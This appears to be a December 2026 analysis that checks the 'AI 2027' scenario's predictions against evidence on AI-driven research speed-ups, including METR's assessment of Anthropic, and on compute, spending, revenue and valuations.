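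Many Americans use AI at work, but far fewer use it every day. Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees used it at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60%. Both surveys cover all kinds of AI, including ordinary chatbots, so the shares that use agents must be smaller. These results are consistent with the scenario's statement that "many companies" would find uses for agents, but a wide range of other results would be too.

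### A model ten times cheaper

In late 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to adapt to particular uses. The closest real match may be OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that it matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task.

A tenfold fall in cost was a fairly safe prediction. A footnote in *AI 2027* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about 50-fold a year, or tenfold in seven months. Epoch AI's newer estimate, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), is about 13-fold a year, or tenfold in almost 11 months. Costs can fall much faster on a single test. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold in less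 than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

No grader seems to have published a verdict on Agent-1-mini. The predicted fall in cost looks roughly right as of 5 December 2026. The scenario was wrong about Agent-1-mini's effect on competition. In the scenario, the model puts OpenBrain far ahead of its rivals, but Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's best model second in November.

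Cheaper models have not yet made it inexpensive to have an AI agent run errands. Zhang and colleagues paid an average of $7.51 each time Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a task on ClawBench. Since it succeeded a third of the time, each completed errand cost about $23. The Chinese model GLM-5 cost 64 cents an attempt, or less than $3 for each success, but it succeeded only a quarter of the time.

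## Is AI speeding up AI research as fast as predicted?

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. If METR is right, AI is speeding up AI research more than *AI 2027* predicted for that date. Earlier evidence mostly suggested a smaller effect than predicted, and Anthropic kept most of the key evidence for the new estimate secret.

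Coding agents matter more to the scenario than errand-running assistants, because AI companies can use them to build better AI. In the scenario, software R&D uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up work on algorithms) rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 1.9 by the end of the year, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March. Each model helps build a better one, and the AI Futures Project says the scenario goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Without a large and growing uplift, AI would keep improving at roughly its earlier rate, and the events that follow in the scenario would happen much later or not at all.

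### How faster coding turns into faster progress

When AI speeds up coding, AI progress speeds up by less, because coding is only part of the research. Suppose a researcher has a six-hour job, half of it writing code and half of it planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding three times as fast (a coding uplift of 3) but doesn't help with the rest, the job takes four hours and the researcher gets 1.5 times as much done.

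Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. If researchers get 1.5 times as much done but have no more computing power, algorithms improve √1.5 (about 1.22) times as fast. This speedup is called the software R&D uplift.

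*AI 2027* attributes half of overall progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so when AI makes algorithmic progress 1.22 times as fast, overall progress becomes about 1.11 times as fast.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | Assumed | 3 |
| Speed-up of all the researcher's work | 6 hours ÷ 4 hours | 1.5 |
| Software R&D uplift | √1.5 | 1.22 |
| AI-attributable acceleration | ½ + ½ × 1.22 | 1.11 |

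The same steps in reverse imply that, for overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, which requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Allowing for different assumptions, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine times. She thinks the necessary speed-up may by now be about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new idea takes more work.

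The scenario's uplifts of 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 by December would make overall progress 1.25 and 1.45 times as fast. In Cotra's model, researchers would have to work 2.25 and 3.6 times as fast to achieve those uplifts.

### METR's trials with programmers

METR has tried twice to measure how AI affects programmers' speed with a randomised trial. In the first, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The data came from February to June 2025, the months around the scenario's publication.

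The programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI companies in 2026, because the programmers knew their projects so well that AI could help them less, and the tools have improved enormously since. But even just after doing the work, the programmers thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. That mistake still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people estimating how much AI helps them.

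METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they don't trust its results. Many more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the trial measures AI's effect on those who gain less. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. And it could not reliably measure how long a task took when a programmer ran several agents at once.

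By the second trial's estimates, programmers worked about 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these numbers were too low. When Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift in August 2026, he treated 1.04 as roughly the minimum and chose 2 as his own figure.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic asks its staff how much its models help them. One of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, gave a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among heavy users. The forum user wunan suspected that these numbers were inflated, but pointed out that if they were accurate, even the most aggressive scenarios, including *AI 2027*, would have underestimated progress.

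In April 2026, when Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, the average answer was that AI made staff 4 times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains what an effect that large would mean. Losing its AI would have to be just as good for Anthropic as keeping it, if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including their thinking and meetings. Redwood considered this very unlikely. A rough guess in the forum discussion of the article was 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering.

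Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. Its criticism applies whether a survey suggests that AI is speeding up research a little or a lot.

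The AI Futures Project has used the surveys to estimate how fast uplift is growing. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times at first and 4 times seven months later. Taken literally, these figures mean that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos was unusually capable for its release date. The growth could be real even if both figures are too high, as long as staff always exaggerate to the same degree. The method doesn't work if they exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic about AI.

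### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure is based on a count of merged code, not on self-reports, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

One reason is that a model can write longer code for the same purpose. Another is that people take on tasks that weren't worth doing when they had to write all the code themselves, and those tasks are worth less than the ones they were already doing. Writing code is also only part of research.

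Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. In all of them, coding agents alone increased a researcher's effective output by a factor of more than 2. His assumption about quality is generous, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

In a survey published in May 2026, people typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR had expected such a gap.

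| Date | Value of work with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.3 (from memory) |
| March 2026 | 2 |
| March 2027 | 2.5 (forecast) |

The answers were mostly consistent, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies. But METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents, which is one reason METR doubts the gains were as large as reported. Respondents also remembered a gain for March 2025, which falls in the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people and different kinds of work, so their results don't contradict each other, but the trial shows that such memories can be wrong.

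None of this evidence showed that AI companies had reached the uplift the scenario predicted. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project gave uplift a grade of 17%, by far its lowest, though this partly reflected a revised starting point. In August it still considered uplift behind schedule.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) started with how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then examined how much of any acceleration came from AI. Earlier studies had mostly started with individual workers instead, without estimating the effect on progress.

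According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

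METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

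The interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its scores would reflect real progress better.

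METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

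Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic could remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose which important findings relied on the hidden evidence. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

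Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

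The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The policy applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its hidden evidence, thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low.

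### Why the scenario's authors say "five months ahead"

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's two estimates that AI caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. This matches 2^0.8 (1.74), which treats the doubling as the product of two speed-ups, 1.74 from AI and 1.15 from everything else. Taking 80% of the extra speed instead would give 1.8 from a doubling, or 1.72 from the index's 1.9-fold growth.

This 1.7 describes overall progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, whereas the uplift of 1.9 forecast for the end of 2026 concerns algorithms alone. The scenario assumes that algorithms and computing power each contribute half of progress, so its forecast corresponds to overall progress 1.45 times as fast. Comparing 1.7 directly with 1.9 would therefore wrongly suggest that AI is slightly behind. The index's growth of 1.9 is a third quantity that happens to have the same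 value as the forecast.

The table converts several of METR's numbers in this way. No grader seems to have published these conversions.

| Source of the estimate | Overall speed-up | Part due to AI, if its share is 80% | Implied software R&D uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, low end of plausible range | 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| METR, index with all developers | 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.6 |
| METR, main estimate | 2 | 1.74 | 2.5 |
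| METR, high end of plausible range | 3 | 2.41 | 3.8 |
| *AI 2027* forecast for the end of 2026 | – | 1.45 | 1.9 |

METR's main estimate is well above the forecast, but its plausible range includes values below the forecast. The result also depends on attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI must be responsible for at least 54% of the acceleration to match the forecast.

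"Five months ahead" means that the scenario does not reach an acceleration of 1.7 until about April 2027. If METR's 1.7 is treated as the speed at one moment, the half-and-half rule gives a lead of only about two months, because the scenario's overall progress rises from 1.45 times the normal rate at the end of December to twice the normal rate in January. But METR measured an average rate since October 2025, and the scenario's twelve-month average does not reach 1.7 until about the beginning of May 2027, a lead of about six months. Anthropic is ahead of the scenario in both comparisons if METR's main estimate is right.

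The forecasters had not expected this. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They published their update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted that any errors would change its main conclusions. They considered several explanations for the model's failure without settling on one, but each explanation brought forward their forecasts for 2027 and after.

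The outcome was predicted to be so unlikely that it should also raise some doubt about the measurement. But forecasters outside the project also underestimated the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 with a new model six weeks earlier.

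### Objections to METR's estimate

The index might have jumped once, when Anthropic built a larger kind of model, rather than starting to rise faster. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which is about five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later but belongs to an older family of models, was only about one point above the trend. If AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research by then, we might expect Opus 4.7 to have improved more.

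Mowshowitz replied that a single jump could explain the scores of public models but not those of the newer internal models that METR included. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted the data quite well. So a jump could account for part of the measured acceleration, but probably not all of it. If the lasting speed-up is 1.63 and AI is responsible for 80% of it, the implied software R&D uplift is just under 2, close to the forecast of 1.9.

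A more serious objection is that coding agents may not have caused the acceleration. After METR's report came out, a note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of forum notes begun that year, compared Anthropic's acceleration with an earlier one at OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that acceleration, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's scores didn't begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025.

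nostalgebraist therefore asked whether Anthropic had simply gained the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. Each company had sped up once, by a similar amount. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the best scores should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

METR accepts that other causes probably influenced the start of the acceleration, but claims that AI is now the main reason progress remains fast. However, OpenAI's faster progress after 2024 also lasted, without much help from agents, so Anthropic's continued fast progress is not enough to show that AI is the cause. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers also fits nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI's earlier acceleration would already have raised the industry's previous rate. METR may be able to counter this explanation with the evidence that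 Anthropic removed, but the public evidence does not rule it out. If AI's share of the acceleration is below about half, uplift is behind the forecast instead of ahead of it.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with what outsiders believed about researchers' productivity a few months earlier. In Cotra's model, a software R&D uplift of 2.5 requires researchers to work about six times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a coding uplift of 2 and expected the extra speed to double every five months, which implies an uplift of only about 2.5 by November. Anthropic's staff say informally that they now work about 12 times as fast, which Cotra notes is close to her own rough estimate of ten. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own speed. Either AI helps Anthropic's researchers far more than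 most outsiders thought in the summer, or it causes less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out. Research includes choosing which problems to work on, and METR's other tests found AI much weaker at that. If Anthropic's models are improving more slowly at that kind of work, the index exaggerates how much closer they are to doing research alone. METR's conclusion covers only one company, which is enough for a comparison with OpenBrain, also a single leading company, but doesn't show that OpenAI or Google has sped up by the same amount.

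## Did data centres, spending and revenue grow as predicted?

*AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to growing computing power, which companies pay for with revenue and investors' money. Most of its predictions about computing power and money have held up. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had almost exactly the power capacity that the scenario gave its fictional company, OpenBrain, and by late 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about six months ahead of the scenario. Company valuations were somewhat behind the scenario, and the stock market was far behind. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the biggest training runs have been.

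### Chips and power

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's data centres in late 2025 are spread across the United States, but fibre cables connect them so well that they work almost as one. They hold 2.5 million H100-equivalents and draw 2 GW. According to a footnote, OpenBrain is building enough to at least double this during 2026.

AI companies rarely publish how many chips they use, so power is easier to check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives figures that OpenAI disclosed: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. These figures probably cover only the computing equipment. If so, adding just over 5% for cooling and other overheads would bring the total to the predicted 2 GW.

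The number of chips is less certain, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Dean put the power needed per H100-equivalent at 1 kW for chips made in 2024 and 0.75 kW for chips made in 2025. At those rates, 1.9 GW would run between 1.9 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so the prediction of 2.5 million was either right or somewhat high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a more thorough method that combines companies' power disclosures with financial filings, analysts' estimates and research on individual data centres.

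Dean expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI's electrical power capacity grew 3.2-fold in 2025. Since chips were also becoming more efficient, its computing power probably grew at least as fast as Dean expected.

The world's total stock of AI chips was also close to the forecast. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The count relied on financial reports and analysts' estimates and covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Dean's forecast passes 15 million around the start of October 2025, so the real total was at most about three months behind. Later estimates put the total nearer 20 million at the end of 2025, which would be slightly ahead of the forecast.

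The forecasts for 2026 look less accurate. The scenario puts AI's peak power use at 38 GW worldwide, but the chips Epoch AI counted in January needed only a little over 10 GW. Even if the stock of chips grew 2.25-fold during the year, as Dean expected, and the new chips were no more efficient, power use would reach only about 23 GW. Dean's table gives 29 GW for 2026, so the scenario's figure was high even compared with the research behind it.

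OpenBrain's own peak in 2026 is 6 GW. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, steady growth would give OpenAI about 4.8 GW at the end of 2026, two to three months behind the scenario. Epoch AI also mentions outside forecasts of 5–6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that both companies were adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, as Dean predicted.

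| Quantity | Prediction | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's power, end of 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's chips, late 2025 | 2.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.9–2.5 million (OpenAI) |
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 15–20 million |
| Leading company's computing costs, 2025 | $16 billion | About $17 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's power, 2026 | 6 GW | About 5 GW (OpenAI) |
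| World's AI power, 2026 | 38 GW | Probably well below 38 GW |
| Leading company's computing costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |

The AI Futures Project's grading in February 2026 also found computing power mostly on schedule. The comparisons for 2026 reflect the evidence available on 5 December, and no grader seems to have published them.

### The largest training run

In the scenario, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-0 with 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025 and Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026. It then trains Agent-2 with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027.

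In February 2026, the AI Futures Project guessed that no training run had clearly exceeded GPT-4.5's. Dean had estimated that OpenAI's main pre-training run of 2024, probably the one for GPT-4.5, used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Agent-1's predicted training run is about 13 times as large, so the guess implies a large shortfall.

Dean's calculation for Agent-1 shows why outsiders find it hard to estimate the size of a run:

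training compute = chips used × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

He assumed that the leading company would have 9% of the world's 18 million H100-equivalents and use 40% of its share for training, or about 650,000 of them. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory but achieves about 30% of that in practice. Over eight months, or 21 million seconds, the total is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

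Outsiders can estimate the company's total number of chips from its power use, but not how it divides them between projects. If it split the same 650,000 chips equally between four training runs, each run would use only 10²⁷ FLOP, but the company's electricity use would look the same. The share of their theoretical speed that chips achieve also varies. Dean assumed 35% for pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and 20% for later training such as reinforcement learning.

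It is also unclear what counts as one training run. AI Futures Project notes that outsiders generally believe GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are different continuations of the same base model, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Counting all the training that went into GPT-5.1 would give a much larger number than counting only its last stage. Dean expected this problem to grow, because he thought later stages of training would use 60% of the leading company's training compute in 2026 and 90% in early 2027.

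That guess may be out of date. Two months after it was published, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the same authors, called it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines what a model can do.

If the guess was right for 2025, companies came close to several of the predicted benchmark scores with much less training compute than OpenBrain uses in AI 2027. That would mean progress came more from better training methods, and less from larger training runs, than AI 2027 predicted.

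### Spending on data centres

OpenAI is spending more on computing than OpenBrain does. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenBrain spends $40 billion that year. If OpenAI ends the year with less power than OpenBrain, it will have paid more for its computing power than Dean expected.

The scenario's claim that OpenBrain had spent $100 billion on its data centres by late 2025 is harder to check. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and those companies' accounts combine the construction costs with the costs of serving other customers.

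The scenario predicted that industry-wide annual spending on data centres would double to $400 billion during 2025. Dean expected $600 billion in 2026. Galileo Research (2026) put the largest technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at about $775 billion, almost twice the 2025 level, which implies that they spent around $400 billion in 2025.

Both totals are at or above the predictions, but they include warehouses, offices and ordinary servers as well as equipment for AI. Dean estimates that only between a third and 55% of capital spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta went on AI servers in 2024. AI data centres would have to account for 77% of the 2026 total of $775 billion to match his $600 billion. The 2026 total was also only planned spending. The four companies spent just over $130 billion in the first quarter, so their spending had to rise considerably to reach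 it.

The scenario's summary box for 2026 also lists "global AI capex" of $1 trillion. This is the cost of all the AI computing equipment in use, not one year's spending, so comparing it with the $775 billion would wrongly suggest a shortfall.

Companies have already committed to spending far more. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $71 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and Anthropic expects to incur $452 billion by the end of 2030. Some contracts require it to pay even if it does not use the computing power.

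Anthropic is counting on further revenue growth to pay for this. If its revenue stayed at the October 2026 rate of $81 billion a year, it would take in about $344 billion between then and the end of 2030, less than its commitments for that period. The scenario also relies on rapid revenue growth to pay for computing power in 2027.

### Revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly above the scenario's prediction at the end of 2025. The prediction for the end of 2026 is $55 billion. Anthropic passed that level around June, and OpenAI is almost exactly on schedule to reach it.

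| Date | Scenario, assuming steady growth | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | $9 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $35 billion | Over $40 billion (August) | Over $65 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $46 billion | About $50 billion | $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | $50 billion | – |
| End of December 2026 | $55 billion | – | – |

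*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) shows Anthropic's revenue rising from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripling in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Dean's research includes a FutureSearch projection that OpenBrain would reach $100 billion in mid-2027. On that path, it would reach $81 billion around April 2027, about six months later than Anthropic did.

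OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and 20% below the company's target, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. If annualised revenue stays at $50 billion, OpenAI will end the year slightly below the scenario's prediction.

The grade for revenue therefore depends on which company is compared with OpenBrain. The prediction is about on time for OpenAI, which the authors used in February, but it came true six months early for Anthropic, which now has the higher revenue.

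Annualised revenue also depends on how each company calculates it. Anthropic projects a year's revenue from 28 days of usage payments and one month of subscription payments, and warns that nobody outside the company has verified the figure. OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of a year's usage revenue. In November, the reported figure for OpenAI fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. At $70 billion, OpenAI would have been several months ahead of the scenario instead of level with it.

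The companies' recorded revenue leads to a similar conclusion. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17 billion in the third quarter. If it takes in at least as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be over $50 billion, compared with $35 billion in the scenario and $45 billion in Dean's forecast. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That suggests a total of roughly $35 billion for the year, close to the scenario's figure.

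This growth also changes the verdict on Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast, which in the spring looked like his clearest miss. The two-year scorecard *Situational Awareness* judged revenue to be well behind the forecast, with OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at $19–20 billion. By August the two companies' combined revenue had passed $100 billion. If his $100 billion refers to the whole industry, he was right to within a month or two, but if it refers to one company, neither had reached it by November.

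### Valuations

In February 2026, the scenario's authors found that OpenAI's valuation had grown at 44% of the predicted pace. By spring, Lifland thought valuations were close to the $1 trillion the scenario predicted for early 2026.

His verdict relied on unofficial prices from private markets, where investors buy and sell shares in companies that are not on a stock exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic had both traded there at valuations slightly above $1 trillion. A reader objected that official valuations were lower. OpenAI's was $852 billion after a record funding round in March. That valuation was unchanged when OpenAI bought back $7 billion of shares from its staff in the summer, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026).

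In November, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic went public and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Those shares were priced at $83 each, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly making the company worth more than $2 trillion. They closed that day at just over $97, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

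The authors have given two figures for the valuation of the scenario's leading company at the end of 2026. Their February grading gives $2.5 trillion, but Lifland later wrote that the scenario seemed to show $3 trillion. Neither the late 2026 chapter nor its summary box includes a valuation, so the figures may come from the small charts that accompany each chapter.

At its first closing price, Anthropic's valuation had grown at roughly 75–90% of the predicted pace, a range that covers both end-of-year figures and different readings of "early 2026". Its share price would have to rise another 43% before the end of December for the company to be worth $2.5 trillion, or 71% for it to be worth $3 trillion. No grader seems to have published this comparison.

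### The stock market

In the scenario, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, but no index is named. The S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large American companies, rose about 11% between the end of 2025 and November 2026, from about 6,850 to about 7,630. The November figure comes from market data shown with Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that American indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. As of 5 December, the prediction looks very likely to fail.

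In the scenario, OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that use AI best lead the rise. Anthropic could not have led the market for most of 2026, because the public could not buy its shares until November. OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public until 2027.

A 30% rise was a bold prediction, since the index has seldom risen that much in a year. But the index is a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing, because share prices also depend on interest rates, wars and what investors already expected. If investors already expected rapid growth in AI revenue before 2026 began, that growth could happen as predicted without pushing prices up much further.

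### What revenue shows about capability

Revenue is useful evidence because customers are unlikely to keep paying for a model that does not help them. Kokotajlo has argued that revenue is therefore "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". Benchmark scores can be less informative, because a company can tune a model to do well on a benchmark without making it more useful.

The AI Futures Project has used revenue as one of three ways to forecast when AI will automate coding. It found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026 the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implied tenfold revenue growth over the next year. The forecasters expected a slowdown and chose fivefold to sevenfold annual growth instead.

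Since then, growth has been slower than either figure. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about 25% between the end of July and the end of October, a rate that would multiply it by 2.4 over a full year. Three months is a short period, and Ehsan reports that revenue jumped in October. But Anthropic warned investors that growth might slow sharply. Meanwhile, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so revenue and capability can grow at very different rates, at least for a few months.

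Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI capability partly because a company chooses how much of its computing power to use for customers. Dean estimated that OpenAI used about a third of its computing power this way in 2024, and he expected the leading company's share to fall to 28% in 2026 and 13% by late 2027. A company with more customers than it can serve could double this share and earn much more without improving its models. In the scenario, OpenBrain instead keeps its best models for research in 2027, so its revenue would understate its AI's capabilities.

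Revenue is weaker evidence that customers value AI if a company spends more than a dollar to earn each dollar. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively to win customers, and in one quarter it made an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic told investors that in the same quarter it made an adjusted profit, which leaves out some costs, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026).

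One reader of the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that if several companies have equally good models, competition may push prices down so far that revenue stays low however capable the models become.

Another reader trusted revenue least of the three methods, because much of it came from companies trying AI out and from deals financed by suppliers. In such a deal, a cloud company might invest in an AI developer, which then spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. Amazon and Alphabet both hold stakes in Anthropic worth billions of dollars, and Amazon also rents computing power to it.

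But such deals mainly inflate the supplier's sales, not the AI developer's. Anthropic also had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, including about 250 that each brought in at least $10 million. A few deals with investors are unlikely to explain revenue from so many customers. However, these figures do not show how many customers are still only experimenting.

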